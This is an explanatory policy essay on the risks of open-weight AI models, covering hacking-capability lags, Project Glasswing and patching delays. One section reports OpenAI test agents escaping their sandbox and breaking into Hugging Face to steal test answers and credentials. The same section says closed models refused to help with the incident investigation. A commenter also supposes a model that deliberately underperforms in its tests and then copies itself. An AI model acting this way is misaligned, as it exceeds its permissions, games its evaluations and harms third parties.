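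Closed models have probably reached the first threshold. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate from test scores was 1.9 times the old rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

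METR measured something slightly different from Greenblatt's threshold. His 1.5 refers only to improvements in methods, not gains from using more computers, and only to the part that AI causes. If AI accounts for a little over half of a doubling, it has by itself made progress about 1.5 times as fast. The speed-up in methods may be greater than this, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3, which would fall short of the threshold.

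Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports steady but uneven progress. Between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and people remained central to the work.

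The change came sooner than Greenblatt had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI).

None of this means that an open model has passed the threshold. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased, and the company finished training the latest of them in September or October. Open models are estimated to lag closed ones by four to six months, which would put an open equivalent in early 2027. But those estimates use closed models that are available to the public, so the real date is probably later. Most people who downloaded such a model would lack the computing power to do much AI research with it. Rival companies and governments could make the best use of it, as a way to catch up.

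Autonomous replication is harder to judge. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed one of the skills it requires, but an AI system that can break into a computer may still be unable to pay for its own hardware or survive a determined effort to shut it down.

On his own terms, Greenblatt's tolerance of open release may end in 2027. Even after that, he isn't sure campaigning against it would make sense. He guessed in 2025 that large companies and governments would not want to publish such models, though he allowed that they might underestimate what a model could do. A commenter gave the example of a dangerous model that deliberately does badly in its developer's tests, is published as harmless, and then starts copying itself. The behaviour of open developers in 2026 only partly supports his guess, since Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 but did eventually publish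 them.

### Plans and forecasts that leave open models out

Greenblatt counts the deaths, but a writer on the forum LessWrong has complained in two essays that most prominent accounts of the near future leave out open models. The earlier essay, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …*, is about scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read story from 2025 in which companies automate their own research and build superintelligence. The story mentions open source once, as something activists talk about. Yet by February 2028 in the story, a closed model can plan the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models stay a year behind, anyone could download that ability in February 2029.

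Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that he had thought about open models a little and was not confident. He gave two reasons for leaving them out. First, he said few groups want to build a super-virus, though he would become much more concerned if someone showed him ten that wanted to and lacked only the know-how. Second, he said that by the time an open model could do the most dangerous things, an "army of superintelligences" working for governments and companies would find the terrorists or, failing that, limit the damage. He argued that a year is so long during an intelligence explosion that models that far behind become irrelevant.

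Kokotajlo's second reason resembles Alexander's hope that aligned closed models will protect people from open ones, and both require the protectors to arrive before the attackers. The later essay, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, from February 2026, objects that models can already give some help with biological weapons while no such army exists. The army would also need to watch people who run open models all over the world, and governments that can barely agree to discuss AI are unlikely to agree to that in two years. The writer says that if Kokotajlo's scenario depends on worldwide surveillance with military enforcement, the scenario ought to include them.

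A slowdown makes the problem worse. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, the leading developers slow down to make their systems safe. According to the essays, this lengthens the period in which people can misuse open models with no superintelligence to stop them. The Indian Express reports that Amodei has since called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support it. If open developers don't join, their models' lag behind closed ones will shrink, and so will the time in which closed models can help people prepare.

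In the February essay, the writer makes a similar complaint about Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which never mentions open models in its nearly 20,000 words, even though they would defeat most of the defences it proposes. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from authoritarian governments, but the writer argues that these governments already use open models for surveillance. The writer still considers open models an important public good and a check on the power of the largest companies, and he wants people to look for alternatives to regulation while there is time.

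In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei agreed that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones. He rejected a ban and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in every country, including China. He also worried that attackers have the advantage in biology, because an AI model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years.

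Testing a model before release would answer the essays' main objection, because that is the last point at which the developer can keep the weights private. But tests can measure only how much a model helps an amateur, not how many amateurs will try. Greenblatt's estimate depends on that number, and Kokotajlo says it would change his mind.

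## The view that open models add little danger and help defenders

Alexander and Greenblatt both expect open models to do serious harm, but decline to campaign against them, mainly because they think the downsides of a campaign would be too great. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2, doubts that current models would do much harm. He gave his reasons in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Mythos. This closed model was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Critics of open weights warned that the world's software would still be full of security flaws when somebody released an open-weight equivalent.

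### Two earlier alarms and a hardware bill

Lambert replies that people raised this alarm over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that it passed both times. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but those models turned out to lack the abilities people feared. Lambert accepts that Mythos is a harder case, because computer security is in fact weak, while the worries about GPT-4 were more hypothetical. He also mentions an alarm that came true, that open image models would let people make fake pictures of others without their consent.

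Lambert also objects that critics treat the lag between closed and open models as fixed. In April he put it at 6 to 18 months, called it "a total blessing", and expected the best closed models to pull further ahead. A few weeks later he wrote in Interconnects that he didn't expect an open model comparable to Mythos in 2026, because Chinese developers were short of computing power. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he cut his estimate of the lag to 3 to 5 months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, a podcast from the same month, he said the gap seemed to be narrowing, when he had expected it to widen. He was right that the lag can change, but so far it has shortened, which weakens his case.

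Lambert's remaining argument is that running an open Mythos would be expensive. He guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), when the largest open models had about 1 trillion. He estimated that running it would take roughly 100 rented H100s, a kind of Nvidia chip, at about $10,000 a day. Attackers would also need software tools, and Anthropic had probably built its own. An open Mythos would therefore help the best attackers, he wrote, but "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He warned readers not to take his numbers as fact.

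The hardware estimate is reasonable for a model of that size. Spheron, which rents out chips, says the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 needs at least 32 H100s. At the same ratio, an 8-trillion-parameter model would need about 91. But Kimi K3 is about a third of the size Lambert assumed for Mythos, and it came third on one general index of ability, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which is Mythos with added safeguards. A general index is a poor guide to hacking ability, but this result suggests that a model can get close to the frontier at a much smaller size than Lambert assumed.

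The price has fallen accordingly. Lambert's figures work out at about $4 per chip per hour, or about $3,200 a day for 32 H100s. Newer chips are cheaper for this purpose. DigitalOcean prices the cheapest single machine that can run Kimi K3 at about $38 an hour, or a little over $900 a day. According to Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but that is for businesses serving many users at once.

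Most teenagers still can't afford $900 a day, but a gang that expects a ransom can. Technical difficulty may deter more people than the price does. Lambert guessed that Kimi K3's size might delay retraining and large-scale use by a month.

By July, Lambert's position had become more conditional. He still thought that publishing Mythos that day would do "relatively minor" harm, though he admitted that there was little public testing to go on. He did not expect this to stay true of stronger models. He called it very safe for closed models to stay several months ahead, and said that publishing a model with no equal would pose serious risks. Like Alexander, he relies on the lag for protection. But in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argues that a US ban on open models above a certain size would not work, because another country would eventually train and publish them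 anyway.

### The open letter

Eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a group of companies asked the US government not to restrict open weights. Nvidia's original copy of their letter (2026) has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and Lambert's company, Interconnects AI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign.

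Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that needs its chips. But self-interest doesn't as easily explain why OpenAI and Google signed, since they mostly sell access to closed models.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', and that open weights let many separate teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Attackers can breach a closed model, and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't see.

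People who hold this view cite the history of open-source software, which many people inspect and which can be more secure as a result. The comparison is only partly apt. Users of open-source software install the fixes its maintainers publish because they want to be safe. If an open model turns out to help with attacks, its developer can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to switch to it.

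The letter asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Like Alexander, the signatories accept that some harm will come first, but they don't discuss how large that first harm might be. Their security argument covers only hacking, where defenders can use a model to find the same holes as attackers, and doesn't mention biological weapons. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but, with biology in mind, disagreed with its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His own reason for opposing a ban on American businesses using Chinese models was that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones who misuse them.

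Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies the argument about single points of failure to politics. If only a few companies and government agencies control the strongest models, they decide who may use them and what questions the models will answer. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable. Anthropic couldn't easily comply without withdrawing both models from everyone, so they were offline for nearly three weeks. The Stimson Center thinks foreign governments will conclude that relying on American AI is risky and may turn to Chinese models instead.

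It also argues that restricting access diverts money and attention from fixing software. Mythos is very good at finding vulnerabilities, but the organisations that have to patch them can't keep up with the reports they already get. Meanwhile, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

The danger of concentrated power is real, and counting deaths from misuse leaves it out. The claim about diverted money is weaker. The administration proposed the cuts and imposed the restrictions, but there is no evidence that it would have spent more on CISA if it had left Mythos alone. Restricting a model is also compatible with patching software, since a few months of restriction give people time to patch. The Stimson Center itself concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

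### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence for this view came from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems based on real software flaws, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and it cut them off from the open internet.

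OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on the hardest problems then got onto the internet and shared their discoveries with one another. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to look for them. An unreleased research model did most of this. Some agents called the break-in unethical and refused to take part, but others carried on after voicing similar doubts. Many already had the answers they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found them.

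The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The agents reached internal systems and stole credentials, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared connected to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring, then had to work out what the intruder had done. The company first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). They refused because an investigator has to show the model large amounts of real attack material, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2,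 Z.AI's open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and stolen passwords from going to another company.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and on 20 July the company connected its agents to the attack. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood what this meant. A closed system failed, and outsiders found out only because one of them was the victim, which is close to what the open letter describes.

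Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. He added that Fable had refused even to proofread the article. Sherman (2026) argued in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that if the US government had banned Chinese models, an American company under attack from another American company's AI would have had only the American models that refused to help.

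The incident is a weaker argument for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 analysed the attack, but Hugging Face doesn't credit it with stopping the attack. It was also weaker than the models it was investigating. According to Forkast, it has 744 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. Reading the log of a break-in is easier than breaking in, so defenders may get much of the benefit from open models well behind the frontier.

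Developers of closed models can also fix the problem that Hugging Face ran into. When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, it said it had given Hugging Face access through a programme for vetted defenders. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme a month earlier, it might not have needed an open model. But vetting is slow, and a small company is unlikely to apply before it has been hacked. Hugging Face advised having a capable model tested and ready to run before an attack, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

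The evidence also gives reason to worry about open models. OpenAI later tested how often its research model tried to break into infrastructure, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make such attempts more than 100 times rarer. It had left those protections off during the July test, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave them off too. Agents that behaved this way while looking for test answers might do so again for a careless user, and a criminal could tell them to. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon.

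### Asking what a release adds

Lambert and the signatories often compare the dangers of open models with those that would exist anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this comparison into a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They complained that researchers would show that an open model could help with something harmful but not check whether a search engine or a closed model would have helped just as much.

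1. Specify the threat: who would attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Find evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They tried the method on automated discovery of software flaws and on fake intimate images. They judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but added considerable risk of fake intimate images. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024, which were nowhere near able to break into a company's systems by themselves.

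The marginal risk of a release depends heavily on what would happen without it. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in two months, the release adds only two months of harm. At Greenblatt's rate of 100,000 expected deaths a year, that would still be about 17,000 expected deaths.

This comparison underlies Lambert's claim that another country will publish what America bans. The claim may well be true, but small additions to the danger add up, and developers who all reason this way can together bring it forward by years. A government deciding on a rule for all developers should compare a world with such models to a world without them, as Greenblatt does.

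The fourth step is difficult when the harm is rare, because a lack of incidents is only weak evidence of safety. Kapoor and his colleagues ask for evidence before restrictions, which makes sense for a common harm, because the evidence will arrive soon and waiting does little damage. For a harm that might kill millions the first time, the decision depends mostly on the sixth step, where the analyst has to say how much uncertainty is acceptable.

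### Whether criminals are as slow as companies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader reason to expect gradual change. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. The last step takes longest. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly however fast the models improve.

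"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model often lacks the information needed to distinguish criminal requests from legitimate ones. An email written for a fraudster may look just like one written for a salesman. The paper therefore favours putting most defences elsewhere, such as in spam filters and secure software. It also argues that trying to stop the spread of models would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. This case doesn't depend on criminals being slow to adopt AI, and the slow pace of adoption by companies may not be a good guide to how fast criminals will move.

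Most of what slows a company's adoption of AI doesn't apply to criminals. A hospital has to train its staff, connect a new tool to old records, satisfy regulators and answer for mistakes. A hacker can download a model and try it the same evening. Hackers can also tolerate a failure rate that would make a hospital abandon the tool. Most of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed, yet the agents still got in.

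The average speed of adoption also matters less for crime. If only 1 per cent of 10,000 hackers took up a new model in its first year, adoption would look slow in a survey, but 100 people would be using the model, and one person is enough for an attack that could kill millions.

Slow institutions may even increase the danger, because most defenders work in institutions. In his essay on Kimi K3, Lambert says that businesses take "an extremely long time" to build their own tools from open models. The signatories are right that an open model becomes available to attackers and defenders on the same day, but if Lambert is also right, a power company may still be deciding how to use the model for defence when attackers have been using it for months.

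Criminals also face delays. A ransomware gang has to negotiate with its victims and launder the money, and a gang whose old methods still make money has little reason to learn new ones. These delays can limit the growth of crime for profit, but they hardly affect someone who only wants to destroy things. The main delay in a biological attack is the laboratory work, and a model that gave better practical guidance could shorten it.

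## The view that the months before open release are the time to prepare

If criminals can use a new open model the day it is released but a power company needs months to fix its systems, the company needs a head start. The lag between closed and open models can provide one. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can choose who uses it, and defenders can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals find them with an open model. People who hold this view mostly assume that the ability will spread, and focus on what defenders can repair before it does.

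The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, applies this view to hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, describes the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones as "a preparation time" for defenders who can use the closed models. AISI put the lag at four to seven months and concluded that this was a short time to prepare.

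The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes alliance had issued a similar warning on 22 June. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says of AI's effect on hacking, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace software its maker no longer supports, and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that none of this advice was new. The statement never mentions open weights, but Uren reads it as a concession that governments can no longer keep these abilities from criminals. He wants policymakers to assume that everyone will have a model as good as Mythos on their desk.

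### Adaptation buffers

The idea is older than Mythos. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replied to people who wanted to keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands indefinitely. She agreed that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she thought a permanent ban would be ineffective and oppressive.

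Toner's reason is that matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper, even though the best model in the world gets more expensive to train every year. She says it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

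Hacking ability seems to have become cheaper even faster than that. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which like Mythos can build complete attacks by itself, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is a twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess for Mythos. An engineer who blogs as jyn estimated in September that a smaller version, GLM-5.3-flash, would run on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. The engineer expected it to be about as good at hacking as the full model or slightly worse, but had no test results for it.

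Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the period in which people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI. It can be longer than the lag between closed and open models because it starts when people can clearly see an ability coming, which may be before any closed model has it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and testers can lengthen it by spotting the ability sooner, for example by running trials of how much a model helps people make bioweapons.

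To prepare for hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equally capable ones, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biological risks, her suggestions include screening DNA orders, developing drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

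The biological measures would take much longer than the lag before open release allows. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. A few months' notice helps much more with a software flaw, which a programmer may be able to fix in two weeks.

Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will be enough, either. If AI moves so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, she is pessimistic about society's chances. Somebody might also discover a technique that makes the models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any time to prepare. Like Alexander, she makes an exception for AI takeover, because people's long experience of adapting to dangerous tools doesn't include machines more capable than themselves.

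### Project Glasswing

The main trial of this approach so far is Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

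Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly a month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, Mythos found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website belongs to a bank, for example.

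Outsiders couldn't check the total. In June, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and complained that the company was asking for trust while almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look. But the secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the project was a large success or mostly publicity.

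Later checks suggest that most of the flaws Mythos reports are real, but that many are less serious than it rates them. The checks cover a separate project, in which Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91 per cent as genuine, but only 62 per cent as both genuine and high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

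### What access did for the firms that had it

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, measured the effect from public records, which don't depend on Anthropic's claims. A flaw that a company discloses normally gets a number in an international register. Mosk counted these disclosures monthly from October 2025 to September 2026 for 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) and for 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have used Mythos.

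The method compares growth in disclosures at the two groups and assumes that, without Glasswing, both would have grown at the same rate. Any extra growth at the Glasswing firms is then the effect of access, which Mosk estimates at about 120 per cent. That is about 36 more flaws a month per firm, on top of an earlier average of 29. The rise was as large for flaws that can be found only by understanding what a program is for as for the simple flaws that AI finds most easily. When Mosk repeated the analysis as if the project had started a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

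Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison, because they are smaller and disclose flaws under stricter national rules. Mosk therefore also used 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not named members at the launch. The estimate drops to about 40 per cent when these firms are the comparison group.

The estimate dropped partly because this comparison has to stop in May, when the effect was still growing, since some of the 26 may have joined in June. Even in the comparison with Chinese firms, the increase over February was only about 27 per cent in the first month of access and 68 per cent in the second. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40 unnamed organisations that had Mythos from the start, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. But large American firms could also use good public models that Chinese firms could not, and to that extent the lower figure is a fairer measure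 of what Mythos itself added, though both figures show that access helped.

It is less clear whether the extra discoveries prevented attacks. Mosk found that the share of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, but the number exploited did not change. If that number stays the same, a 120 per cent rise in disclosures is enough by itself to lower the share by 55 per cent. The result is good evidence that publishing so many flaws didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that Mythos deprived them of flaws they would otherwise have used.

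### From a discovery to a repaired computer

Finding a software flaw protects people only once the flaw is patched. Someone has to confirm that it is real, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and publish it, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install the patch.

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have struggled with the first steps. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, of which the company had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes were new since early September. The maintainers of curl, a widely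 used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities.

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, probably undercounts fixes. Garrity, who compiles the count, noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202. But even a few hundred fixes would be a small fraction of nearly 38,000 findings.

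Companies do better at fixing flaws in their own code. Mosk found no sign that Glasswing firms became slower at fixing flaws reported by outsiders, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. But the data cover only flaws that the firms eventually fixed and disclosed. His estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's larger group of partners found in a similar time, so there may be a large backlog of undisclosed flaws.

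Installing patches takes even longer. Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 13,000 organisations and examines flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers. Organisations should patch these first, but CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch one fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent. The figures draw on more than a billion patching records, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* by Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied the records.

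Those figures describe 2025, before the surge in software flaws. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, compared with about 100 in an average month of 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws registered this year are on the government's list, so a busy administrator can start with those, but a flaw is added only after somebody has exploited it.

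A patch also endangers anyone who doesn't install it, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to take skill and time. In November Google described at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The US government gave its agencies three days to patch one flaw that month.

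Old and industrial systems take the longest to patch. The Five Eyes agencies single out operational systems (the computers that run physical equipment) with long update cycles. jyn explains that engineers often have to visit such machines in person, or update them a few at a time to keep the service running. Some machines run software so old that a patch for the current version won't fix it. In November the security company SonicWall told customers to replace an entire generation of its firewalls. A hospital that has to find the money for a new firewall will take longer than one that has to restart a server.

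Fixing flaws and installing the patches takes up most of the time before open release. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. A typical organisation then takes 43 days to install the patch, for a total of 133 days. About 140 days passed between the announcement of Mythos and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Many organisations could therefore still have been exposed to a flaw that Mythos found on the first day.

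Some defenders are trying to shorten the process. According to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026), Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, will now publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 30 days in 2028. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install patches written by AI before its engineers finish checking them. Both changes are meant to speed up fixes, but they add risk. Google may expose people who use software from a company that is slow to patch it, and a hasty patch may break something.

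### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

An open developer can lengthen the window by delaying the release of its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Besides working on safeguards with its security partners, Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400. It argued that the world needs "an open shield" because attackers will have open tools too.

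The delay set a precedent, but two weeks is very short. A maintainer takes about that long to patch one serious flaw, and users then still have to install the patch. The time spent on safeguards may not have achieved much either, because users can remove them, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights. Most of the time to prepare was the period since April, which Z.ai had no part in providing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Glasswing had been a head start on models like Mythos, and that such models had "now arrived".

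In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs users only the computing power to run them. He proposed mandatory tests to identify dangerous models, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. But the statement gives no threshold and doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. A regulator could forbid its release, delay the release by six months or require the developer to retrain the model, and the argument for a preparation window would support any of these.

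Two of Amodei's other proposals would give defenders more time by slowing Chinese developers, though his main aim is to stop authoritarian governments from overtaking the US. He wants the US to stop selling advanced chips to China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Anthropic would also benefit commercially. The Next Web points out that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, though it adds that this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

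### Defenders without access

Restricting a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. Glasswing began with some of the world's richest technology companies and left out nearly every hospital, water company and small software firm. Z.ai objected to this when it released GLM-5.3, saying that a few closed-model companies should not decide who gets advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen report. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worries that open models close to the frontier are spreading while most defenders still can't use Mythos. Restriction also doesn't reliably keep attackers out. Anthropic investigated how a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through one of its suppliers, according to The Week's *AI arms race*.

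Supporters of restricted access can reply that most defenders don't write the software they depend on. A hospital that runs Windows needs Microsoft to find the flaws, and gains nothing from searching for them itself. Some evidence suggests that firms outside the project benefited too. Mosk followed independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

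The restriction was also meant to be temporary. By late May Anthropic was planning to release models of similar ability to all customers within weeks, with stronger safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic promises wider access to the less restricted Mythos 5 for defenders it has vetted. Defenders who can't get it can still use ordinary models such as Claude Opus 4.7, which business customers used to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks.

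The reply is weakest for organisations that write their own software or have to investigate a break-in, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to help. A company outside the countries that Anthropic serves can't apply for access. If ordinary models are good enough to protect most defenders, they are also good enough for many attacks, so the time to prepare for those attacks had ended before Glasswing began.

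## How far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability

The time defenders have to prepare depends on how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. Most testers in 2026 put the lag at four to seven months. But two open models beat most of the closed ones on one test in November, and on another test an open model did worse than a closed model seven months older. The testers used tasks of very different difficulty, and they didn't all count the months the same way.

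### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open model's score on an index of general ability, finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the days between the two releases. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

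The length of the lag depends on which dates you count between. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Fable 5.1 was 93 days old. If you count from Fable 5.1's release to the current date, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. The 64 days between the two models' releases better measure how long defenders had to prepare.

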